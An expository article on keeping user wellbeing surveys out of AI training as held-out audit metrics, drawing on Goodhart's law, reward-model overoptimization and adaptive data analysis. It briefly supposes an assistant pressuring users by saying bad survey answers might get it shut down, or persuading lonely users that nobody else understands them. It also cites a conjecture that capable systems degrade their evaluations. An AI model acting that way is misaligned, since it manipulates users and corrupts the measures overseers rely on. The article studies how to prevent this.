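# Keeping user wellbeing measures out of AI training as held-out audit metrics

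## What it means to hold a wellbeing measure out of training

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude learn how to respond through training, which uses scores to rank one response, or one version of the model, above another. Most of these scores rate the response, for instance on whether it is correct or whether the user liked it. A wellbeing measure is instead meant to show how the user's life is going, and it usually comes from a survey about life satisfaction, loneliness or low mood.

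Developers now run such surveys on their own customers. For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*. Life satisfaction barely changed over those six months. People's sense of their own capability fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among 18- to 24-year-olds. The study was observational, so it cannot show whether Claude contributed to the decline.

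Suppose a developer ran a stricter study. It gives a new version of its assistant to one randomly chosen group of users, leaves another group on the old version, and finds from a survey three months later that the people with the new version feel worse. The developer can train on the survey, which means using the answers to adjust the model so that later versions earn higher scores. Or it can keep the survey out of training, look for the cause by other means such as reading transcripts or interviewing users, fix what it finds, and run the survey again to see whether the fix helped. A survey used in this second way is an audit metric, a measure used to test a system but not to train it. Engineers call data or measures kept out of training for this purpose "held-out".

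Training on the survey is attractive because it directly targets what went wrong. But a model trained to raise a score may do so without improving people's lives, a problem social scientists call Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. The developer would then have no held-out measure left to detect the failure. The seriousness of this risk depends on what the score measures and how it influences the model.

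### Reports, reactions and graded conversations

"Wellbeing metric" can refer to at least three different things, but only users' own reports about their lives are wellbeing measures in the sense above. Psychologists collect these reports with standard questionnaires. The Satisfaction With Life Scale asks people how far they agree, from 1 to 7, with five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." The UCLA Loneliness Scale asks how often people lack companionship or feel left out, and the PHQ-9 asks how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms of depression. Researchers have checked these scales against other evidence, such as clinical interviews. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead. Faisal relays a complaint from Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, that validated measures would have been fairly easy to use. Self-reports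 are also slow to collect, and many respondents drop out between surveys. Only 28 percent of Anthropic's March respondents answered again in September.

An approval signal is a user's immediate reaction to a response, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers. It is easy to collect and arrives within seconds, but it is weak evidence of how the user will be doing in a month. Someone who is furious with their sister may well prefer the answer that takes their side. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. This was part of its explanation for a GPT-4o update that flattered users and that it had to withdraw.

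Some benchmarks grade the assistant's behavior, mostly in conversations with simulated users. The largest in scope is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, each metric naming one behavior. The assistant passes a metric by showing the behavior if it is desirable (460 metrics) or avoiding it if it is harmful (349 metrics). A language model wrote three situations per metric, each in a teenage and an adult variant, for a total of 4,854 scenarios. Testing ten models on them produced 48,540 conversations.

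Another model plays the user for up to six turns and tries to make the assistant fail. In one example, a learner torn between a design course and a programming course keeps demanding a verdict as the enrollment deadline nears. The metric is whether the assistant still invites the learner to weigh their own interests. A judge model then reads the transcript and decides whether the assistant did so.

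The ten models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. They differed far more in avoiding the harmful behavior (from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra) than in showing the desirable one (59.2% to 75.1%). Learning and skill development had the lowest pass rates, at 45.9% for desirable behavior and 16.3% for avoiding harm. In one transcript, Terra helped a user compare a dull job with an offer in another city. It began with a balanced framework, but after the user had pressed it several times, it told them to turn the offer down.

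There is reason for some caution about these numbers even as measures of behavior. The majority verdict of outside experts matched the judge model's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but the experts found the sample conversations a fair test of the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments. On one of the 26 benchmarks, all ten models failed every harm-avoidance test, a result that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit before they attribute it to the models. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and ranked second.

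The limitations section of the ImpactBench paper describes the metrics as behavioral proxies, measurable stand-ins for something harder to measure. They do not measure anyone's wellbeing. The project's home page, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, is less careful and describes ImpactBench as "measuring AI's impact on human well-being". The paper also acknowledges that a pass on supporting users' agency does not show that any user became more autonomous, and it could not show this because the user in the conversation is simulated by software.

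An experiment suggests that AI use can affect people's wellbeing in ways their conversations with the assistant don't show. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for two weeks reported less loneliness than those who stopped for one day (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference persisted two weeks after they had resumed using AI. Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity. In their written answers, participants described asking other people for help that they would otherwise have sought from the assistant. A judge model could pass all their old conversations with the assistant, because they had been missing conversations with other people.

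Other behavioral evaluations share this limit. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The evaluator Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) is closer to real life because it examines 1.5 million real Claude conversations to find those that undermine a user's own judgment. But even real transcripts don't show what happens to users after the conversation ends.

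### From base model to launch

OpenAI described its training procedure in its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, and other developers use broadly similar ones. The procedure starts with a base model, which has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example responses written by people or by existing models.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, the developer's software scores each one, and a small adjustment to the model's internal parameters makes high-scoring responses likelier and low-scoring ones rarer. People cannot read millions of responses, so much of the scoring falls to reward models. A reward model has typically seen many thousands of pairs of answers, with a note of which one people preferred, and from these it predicts how people would rate an answer that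 nobody has looked at. Several signals usually count at once, among them correctness, safety and whether users like the response. In the simplest arrangement the total is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is one signal's score for the response, and each w is the weight the developer gives that signal. OpenAI writes that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behavior at the end of training. Adding a signal therefore changes the influence of all the others, even if their weights stay the same.

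Training produces more than one candidate model. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into a single updated model. This model goes through offline evaluations (fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality), hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and safety tests. If it still looks good, the company runs an A/B test before launch. A small number of users get the new version, and staff compare their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use with those of everyone else. None of the measures that OpenAI named for the A/B stage in 2025 involved asking users how their lives were going.

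### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning has long split data into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training set. Engineers compare different versions of the model on the validation set and keep the best one. They then run that version on the test set, which they haven't used before, and report the score. They don't report the validation score because it overstates how good the chosen version is. If twenty versions are equally good, one will still score highest by luck, and its lead will disappear on new examples.

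A developer using a wellbeing survey can hold out the people, the questionnaire, or both. Suppose it trains a model on the loneliness answers of 10,000 users and then gives the same questionnaire to 10,000 others. Using new respondents guards against a model that has only learned the quirks of the first group, but not against one that has learned to draw cheerful answers out of anybody, for example by telling users how well connected they sound. Both groups would then report less loneliness even though their friendships had not changed. This is score inflation, in which a score rises more than the construct (the thing it is supposed to capture). To detect it, the developer needs a different measure that was not used in training.

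### How a score reaches the model

A wellbeing survey can be used in several ways that fall between leaving the results unread and using them as the training reward, and most of the practical disagreement is about these intermediate uses. Under a loose definition, a measure is held out as long as the training algorithm never receives its score. Under a strict definition, it must be handled like a test set, so nobody who shapes a version of the model may respond to that version's score before the version is final.

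| Level of influence | What the developer does with the score | Held-out, loosely? | Held-out, strictly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Opens the results only after launch | Yes | Yes |
| Dashboard | Shows the running score to staff during development | Yes | Only if those staff do not shape the model |
| Launch gate | Blocks any version that scores below a set level | Yes | Only on the first attempt |
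| Selection | Releases the best-scoring of several finished versions | Yes | No |
| Staff goals | Ties targets or bonuses to the score | Yes | No |
| Reward | Trains the model to raise the score | No | No |

The levels differ in how much information from the measure they feed back into development. A launch gate returns one bit, pass or fail, each time a team tries it. Choosing the best of eight versions conveys at most three bits. Reinforcement learning returns far more, because it scores every response throughout training. But the order in the table is only a rough guide to how much optimization pressure the measure is under. A team that fails a gate, then adjusts the model and tries again twenty times, has done something very like selection, and the score of the version that finally passes is partly due to luck.

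Tying staff goals to a wellbeing survey still optimizes the model for the survey, through the choices employees make. People whose bonus depends on a loneliness score will choose training examples and reward weights with that score in mind, and they can try again every week. The loose reading of "held out" allows such goals because the training algorithm never sees the survey.

Using a life-satisfaction survey as a reward also takes an extra step, because a survey answer can't be matched to a single response the way a thumbs-up can. It reflects several months of a person's life, which may have included a thousand messages to the assistant as well as events such as a divorce. To train on it, a developer would probably have to build a reward model that reads a conversation and predicts the later survey answer. The assistant would then learn to get high scores from the reward model. Those scores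 are a proxy for the survey answer, which is itself a proxy for wellbeing.

Measures also move between levels. OpenAI's tests for hallucination and deception had served mostly to track progress, which is dashboard use. In May 2025 the company committed to treating such behavior as grounds for blocking a launch. Later that year, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company had taught the model, with help from mental health experts, to respond better to people in distress, and that responses falling short of the desired behavior had dropped by 65–80%. The drop is good evidence that training moved the model toward the experts' standard, but only a separate measure could establish whether users felt any better.

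Even a sealed survey is held out in the strict sense for only one release at a time. Once the developer opens the results, they will influence the next version, as they should. A survey repeated at every release therefore works, in the long run, like a dashboard that updates slowly.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend two of these levels at once: that developers routinely run human-impact tests before release, and that they use failures on autonomy, learning and dependence in training. Each suggestion is reasonable by itself, but a developer that used the same 809 metrics for both would be testing its model on metrics it had already trained on. It would have to decide beforehand which metrics to train on and which to hold out.

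## Why measures weaken when they become targets

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Economists measure money in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would have disturbed them anyway, but the breakdowns were worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

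The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a conference in Sydney that year. He gave the name Goodhart's law to the claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. In his own account, reprinted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that authorities like to show that they have met the targets they set, and may overlook manipulation to claim success.

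In the 1970s, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programs, described a related problem, now known as Campbell's law. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart did. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve. Where officials judged police departments by this rate, some officers corrupted the data by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Justice was also corrupted, because burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed.

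Campbell expected the same trouble with surveys. He predicted that if a city judged its services by opinion polls, local organizations would campaign for residents to answer a particular way, just as they campaign for votes. He also noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although the city guarded its elections far more carefully. He thought they were right, because jobs and power depended on the votes, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

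The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is more absolute than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency, and it leaves out Campbell's point about damage to the process being measured. If a developer trains an assistant on a loneliness survey, Goodhart's concern is that the scores will stop tracking how lonely people are, even if everyone involved is honest. Campbell's is that staff will manipulate the survey and that this will make the assistant worse.

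### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a metric can break its relationship with a goal. Here, the metric is the survey score and the goal is the user wellbeing it is meant to measure.

Regressional Goodhart arises because M equals G plus some noise, which is also why a winning version's validation score is too high. Suppose a developer surveys the users of eight finished versions and releases the one whose users report the least loneliness. If noise accounts for half of the variation between versions, a winner that beats the average by 0.2 points probably has a real advantage of about 0.1. The central banks may have had this problem too, since the steadiest relationship in the historical data was probably steady partly by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided", whereas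 *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat and says to "just use Bayes", which here means discounting the score for its noise. Both are right, because discounting gives the developer a realistic estimate of the winner's advantage but still leaves some gap between score and construct. The winner is still the best choice on the evidence, so this effect alone leads to disappointment more than to harm.

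Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limits. On a loneliness survey, people who say they never lack companionship usually have friends. Training that pushed millions of users toward that answer might produce people who never lack companionship because they talk to the assistant all evening. Such people were rare when psychologists tested the questionnaire, and their answer, though honest, would not indicate that they had friends.

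Causal Goodhart occurs when optimization changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. People with friends tend to mention their weekend plans, and they also report less loneliness. A reward model trained to predict survey answers from conversations might therefore give high scores to conversations about weekend plans. The assistant would learn to ask about the weekend, and users would talk about it more without gaining any friends. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favor length, and the assistant will write longer answers that are no better.

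Adversarial Goodhart, the mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant connect most closely with Campbell's law, involves someone with aims of their own. A product team whose bonuses depend on the loneliness survey could send it only after conversations that went well, or leave out people who had stopped using the app. A capable assistant could also interfere, for instance by telling users that bad survey answers might get it shut down. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its 2022 experiments too weak for such strategies, but warned that later ones might manage them. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) conjecture that beyond some level of capability, AI systems go from gaming an evaluation to degrading the evaluation system itself, though they have worked out only part of the mathematics.

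### What holding the survey out prevents

If the survey never enters the reward, training cannot reward the assistant for the effect that asking about weekend plans has on the predicted survey answer, or for influencing how people fill in the questionnaire. Holding the survey out prevents these causal and adversarial failures on the model's side, but it does not stop a team from gaming the survey for its bonus.

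Holding the survey out of training makes extremal failures less likely, because the training algorithm no longer pushes survey scores toward their limit. If the developer still uses the survey to choose among eight finished versions, the chosen version's score can be only as extreme as the most extreme of the eight. Repeated rounds of choosing can push scores further, so in that case holding the survey out only slows the movement toward extreme scores.

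Surveying a fresh sample of users only slows the regressional problem if the results influence which version users get. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a developer that repeatedly proposes several new versions, tests them on a fresh sample, and adopts the top scorer if it appears to beat the current version. If every candidate is slightly worse than the current version, noise will still make some look better, and the developer will sometimes adopt one. Each adoption looks like an improvement, but true quality declines. If every candidate is worse by 0.01 points on a five-point scale and the developer adopts one in four rounds out of ten, quality will have fallen by 0.2 points after fifty rounds. Larger samples make such mistakes rarer, and more candidates per round make them more common.

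Scores on a held-out survey can also become inflated if the developer trains on another measure with the same weakness. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two correlated tests. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, which help with both, the remaining relationship between the two scores weakens. Similarly, training on thumbs-up ratings might teach an assistant to cheer people up for an hour. Scores on a mood survey sent within that hour would rise too, even though nobody had trained on them. A survey three months later, or a count of how often people see their friends, would make a better audit metric because it is less likely to share that weakness.

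### Effort and the tasks nobody measures

Even a perfectly accurate loneliness score would cover only one part of what a developer wants from an assistant. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a similar problem in employment, where an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. If pay depends on the measured tasks, the worker shifts effort toward those and away from the rest.

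Wang and Huang apply this multitask model to AI training. In their version, the evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality, and the AI system has a fixed budget of effort to divide among all of them. Its behavior depends partly on the reward and partly on whatever it has absorbed of the developer's real aims, in proportions λ and 1 − λ. If the developer's true weight on dimension i is wᵢ and the reward's weight is rᵢ, the system behaves as though the weight were

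λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the dimension, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

For example, relieving loneliness and giving candid advice might matter equally, but the evaluation might cover only loneliness. If the true weights and the reward's weight are all 1 and λ is ½, the effective weights are 1 for loneliness and ½ for candor. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into loneliness and 20% into candor, although the developer wants an even split. Compared with that split, the system does 26% better on loneliness and 37% worse on candor, and the total is 5% lower.

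The model also supports training on wellbeing. Wang and Huang prove that dimensions outside the evaluation tend to get too little effort. If a developer rewards correctness and user approval but not wellbeing, wellbeing is one of those dimensions, and adding a survey to the reward would direct more effort toward it. A developer that holds the survey out has to look after wellbeing another way, such as by training on experts' standards for good responses. The closer λ is to 1, the less the developer can rely on aims the system has already learned.

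Wang and Huang call reward hacking, in which an AI system earns high scores without doing what its developer wants, "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their proof supports the weaker conclusion that training on an incomplete measure falls short of the best possible result. It compares the trained system with one that divides its effort ideally, not with the system before training, so it doesn't show that training makes the system worse.

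The fixed budget also means that more effort on one dimension always leaves less for the others. In other multitask models, the effect depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. An assistant that learned to help shy users phone an old friend might reduce their loneliness and build their confidence. If it learned to keep them company itself, it might improve their loneliness scores but weaken their friendships.

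### Neal's case for two systems

In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (2013), the economist Derek Neal argues that the features that make a test good at measuring also make it easy to game. He considers school systems that use the same exams to track what students know and to judge their teachers. To compare this year's scores with last year's, a testing agency must either repeat some questions or try out new ones on other students beforehand. In many systems, a fifth or more of the questions come from the previous year's exam. Agencies also favor question formats that have given consistent results in trials. This matters little while nobody gains from higher scores, but once teachers are judged on them, they have reason to drill students on old questions and familiar formats, and scores can rise faster than knowledge.

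Neal finds a similar pattern in the licensing exam for American accountants. Between 2005 and 2010, the pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40% to over 50%, while the content and format stayed roughly the same. In 2011 the accountants' institute changed the format but made no significant change to the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth before partly recovering in 2012. The institute said that a higher pass rate "simply means that candidates are better prepared". Neal thinks that test-preparation companies had been teaching candidates how to handle the old format. This is an inference from the timing, but it is more plausible than a sudden drop in what accounting students knew.

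Neal thinks some exams still work when candidates are coached. The accountants' exam can still pick out the best candidates if all of them are coached and the better accountants learn the tricks at least as well as the others. Judging teachers by test scores is different, because its purpose is to improve teaching, and coaching takes up class time. Choosing among finished versions of an assistant is more like the accountants' exam, and can work if all the versions' scores are inflated by about the same amount. Training on a survey is more like judging teachers by test scores, since it changes what the assistant does in every conversation.

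Neal proposes two systems because, as he wrote in a slide presentation, attempts to make one system serve two functions "create two failures". A standard test with repeated questions would track students' knowledge, and teachers would have nothing to gain or lose from the results. A separate test for judging teachers would change its questions and formats unpredictably, so coaching would be of little use. Nobody could compare its scores from year to year, but Neal and his colleague Gadi Barlevy show that it is enough to rank students against others who started at a similar level.

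Standard wellbeing questionnaires have the features that worry Neal. The five statements on the Satisfaction With Life Scale have to stay the same so that researchers can compare answers over time, and they are public, so they may well be in AI models' training data. Under Neal's argument, a developer could still train on wellbeing data if it used a different instrument for the audit. It might train on questions that change every month and keep the fixed questionnaire for the audit. The hard part would be keeping that questionnaire low-stakes. If executives began to judge teams by it, those teams would have the same incentives as Neal's teachers.

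### When optimizing a proxy still helps

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and training on a proxy often improves the target it stands for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the four mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimization doesn't always reduce performance on the real target. Several recent papers work out when a proxy helps.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the score as M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error. They model optimization by keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising the threshold. If the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the goal varies more than the error, the expected value of the goal keeps rising. For large m it is approximately

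E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. If the error is independent of the goal and has half its variance, about two-thirds of each additional point on the score is real. A developer in this position could expect training on the survey to help users.

The survey would become less useful for comparing the best versions. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, among cases that score above a threshold, the correlation between score and goal falls toward zero as the threshold rises. The remaining scores bunch together just above the threshold while the real effects stay spread out. They call this benign Goodhart because the goal still improves.

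The problem is worse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest scores are negatively correlated with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal, so that the expected goal falls to its minimum as optimization continues. A survey scale from 1 to 7 limits how large the error in an answer can be, but an assistant could still get sevens by pleading for them.

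A developer can't tell from a strong correlation before training which of these situations it is in. Imagine that an assistant has a hundred ways of talking to a lonely user. For 99 of them, better survey answers go with better lives. The hundredth, which the assistant rarely uses, is to convince users that nobody else understands them, which harms them but gets the best survey answers. The developer would find a strong correlation between survey answers and users' lives, but enough training on the survey would lead the assistant to the hundredth approach. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which training makes acceptable outputs rarer even though the reward had looked predictive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that a proxy needs validation under the same optimization pressure it will face in use.

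The effect of errors in the reward also depends on how the model behaves before training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that errors have almost no effect if they concern responses the model hardly ever gives at the start. This protection weakens as training goes on, because the highest starting probability the proof allows for these responses shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

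Some errors in a reward can help training. Training reinforces common responses more often than rare ones, so a model can get stuck on a common but mediocre response, such as telling every lonely user "That sounds hard." A reward that wrongly gives this response a low score can push the model toward something better. In experiments with language models, measures of reward quality based on this theory typically predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy, although the correlation could still be weak.

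Developers can also limit how strongly they optimize. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves Goldilocks' law, which says that even when a proxy can carry only a little information about the true goal, some proxy lets a sufficiently limited agent improve on current performance. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe instead, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar change during training, where high rewards go with real quality early on, but the relationship breaks down once the model reaches unfamiliar kinds of output. A developer could therefore train lightly on a wellbeing survey and stop before that point. But the survey score may keep rising after real wellbeing has begun to fall, so the developer would need a measure it had not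 trained on to know when to stop.

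## How often a held-out sample can be consulted before it misleads

A developer that plans to stop training when results on a held-out survey start to worsen has to keep checking them, and each check influences what the team does next. Suppose it has conversations and loneliness answers from 10,000 users. In one analysis, users who get shorter replies seem less lonely, so the team shortens the replies. In another analysis of the same users, jokes seem to help, so the team adds jokes. Some of these patterns hold for users in general, and others appear only in this sample by chance. As the team acts on more of them, the survey answers increasingly shape the design, even though the training algorithm never receives those answers.

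In adaptive data analysis, each question an analyst asks depends on the answers to earlier ones. Ordinary corrections for testing many hypotheses don't cover this, since they assume the analyst chose the questions without looking at the data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of how many such questions an analyst can answer accurately from one sample.

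### How a sample leaks into the design

A year later, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem on random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 attributes and a randomly assigned label, so no attribute could predict the label. They used half of the records as training data and held out the other half. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half, and let them vote on the label. The vote was right for more than 63% of the held-out records, although no method could do better than 50% on new ones.

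The analyst had used the held-out half only to check each attribute, which looks like good practice. Each check revealed very little about the held-out data, but the vote combined 500 small chance correlations that all biased the result in the same direction. In a wellbeing survey, the attributes could be features of conversations, such as jokes or questions about the weekend, and the label could be whether the user is lonely.

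A held-out sample becomes more misleading as the analyst asks more questions of it. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describes a similar case where the analyst checks attributes on a single data set. The final vote appears right 55% of the time with one question for every ten records, and 67% of the time with one question per record. Its true accuracy is 50% in both cases.

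### How many questions a sample supports

The theory assumes that a researcher samples n people independently from one population. Each question asks for the average of something scored from 0 to 1, such as the share of users who feel lonely. The analyst wants answers to k questions, all within α of the population's true averages. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim, Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports the growth rates in the table, which omits constants and some logarithmic factors.

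| When the analyst chooses the questions | What the analyst sees | People needed | Questions that n people support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in advance | Exact averages | log k / α² | Exponentially many in n |
| One after another | Exact averages | k / α² | About α²n |
| One after another | Exact averages from new people each time | k log k / α² | Slightly fewer than α²n |
| One after another | Averages with random noise added | √k / α² | About α⁴n² |

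If the analyst sees exact averages, doubling the sample doubles the number of questions it can support. With added noise, doubling the sample quadruples the number. It may seem odd that less accurate answers about the sample give more accurate answers about the population. The reason is that noise hides the individuals. The methods in this field mostly rely on differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect people's data. If x and x′ are two samples that differ in one person, a method M meets the standard when, for every set S of possible outputs,

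Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

with ε and δ small. An analyst who can learn almost nothing about any one respondent can't fit the design to the quirks of particular respondents. Bassily and colleagues prove that answers which meet this standard and stay close to the sample's averages are also close to the population's. The noise has to be large, though, with a standard deviation of about k^¼/√n. For 100 questions to 10,000 people that is roughly 0.03, several times the ordinary sampling error of one average.

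Without further assumptions, no method can reliably answer many more than n² questions. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any method without randomness, such as rounding the averages by a fixed rule, fail after only about n questions.

These results matter less for surveys than the table suggests. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) found that adding noise has better proven guarantees than using new people for each question only when the sample and the number of questions are both large. The guarantees also have to hold against an analyst who is trying to overfit, which most product teams are not doing. In *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, Jung, Ligett and colleagues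 (2019) later lowered the sample size at which noise becomes the better method, but acknowledged that the field had not yet had much influence on practice.

For a developer with a few thousand respondents, the practical choice is usually to split them into groups, one for each question. By the formula in *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024), 10,000 people split into eight groups can answer eight successive questions, with 95% confidence that all eight answers are accurate to within 0.05. With nine groups, each would be too small to maintain that accuracy and confidence.

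### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets analysts reuse a held-out sample. Analysts can use the training sample freely but can access the held-out one only through the algorithm. Suppose a team has a model that predicts from conversations whether a user is lonely, and it is correct for 70% of the people in the training sample. The team wants to know whether it works as well on other users.

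1. The developer sets a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget for the number of failed checks. The algorithm adds a little random noise to the threshold.
2. For each question, the algorithm computes the average in both samples and compares the gap between them with the threshold, after adding more noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average, here 70%. The team learns only that the two samples roughly agree, and the budget stays the same.
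4. If the gap is larger, perhaps because the model is right about only 58% of the held-out people, it returns the held-out average plus noise, which might come to 57%. It then takes one unit from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Questions whose answers hold up on the held-out sample therefore barely reduce its reliability. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that fail the check grows more slowly than n². When the simulated analyst used Thresholdout on the random records, the overfitting disappeared, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 0.04.

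For m questions, an error of at most τ, a failure probability of β and a budget of B, the theorem requires a held-out sample of order

(ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The constants that this formula leaves out are very large. For ten questions, an error of 0.1, a failure probability of 5% and a budget of one, the full theorem's guarantee requires about a million held-out people. Using a separate group of 300 people for each question would give the same guarantee with 3,000. Dwork and colleagues write that the values in their proof are "not intended for direct application", and they used less demanding ones in the experiment. For a survey of typical size, the support for Thresholdout therefore comes more from experiments than from the theorem.

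### The Ladder and pass-or-fail answers

Another approach is to give analysts fewer results. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions, where participants submit predictions repeatedly and see how well each submission scores on hidden labels. The competition platform Kaggle showed these scores to five decimal places. A participant who knew nothing about the task could exploit this by submitting random guesses, keeping those that got more than half the labels right, and submitting their majority vote. With n hidden labels, the leaderboard's error after k submissions can reach the order of √(k/n).

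The Ladder shows a participant a new score only if it beats their best so far by a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by the margin only a limited number of times, so participants learn little about the hidden labels. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^⅓. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, Kaggle's method gave a strongly biased score, while the Ladder's error stayed within ordinary chance variation.

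However, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking of 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality contest, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already using the Ladder. Re-tests of AI benchmarks provide some evidence of how often people show this restraint.

The Ladder would make a poor wellbeing audit as it stands, because it hides bad results. If a new version made users lonelier, the team would see the old best score again. A developer could reverse the rule and release a score only when it is worse than every earlier one by the margin, and the same error bound would apply.

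A pass-or-fail gate releases even less information. Dwork and colleagues point out that if everything the analyst has seen fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible histories, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^b times what it would be for a test chosen in advance. A single test needs about 600 people to have less than a 5% chance of overestimating an average by more than 0.05. Each earlier pass-or-fail result adds about 140 people, so a test that follows ten of them needs about 2,000, compared with 6,600 for eleven separate groups of 600. The smaller number is enough only if the team sees nothing except the passes and failures, because showing staff the scores or a breakdown by age group would release many more bits.

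Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same reasoning to AI systems that revise themselves. In their experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and learned only which change, if any, the test had accepted. All the changes accepted under their method were real improvements, whereas up to 20.7% of those accepted under the other methods they tried were not. The final program was about as good as those the other methods produced.

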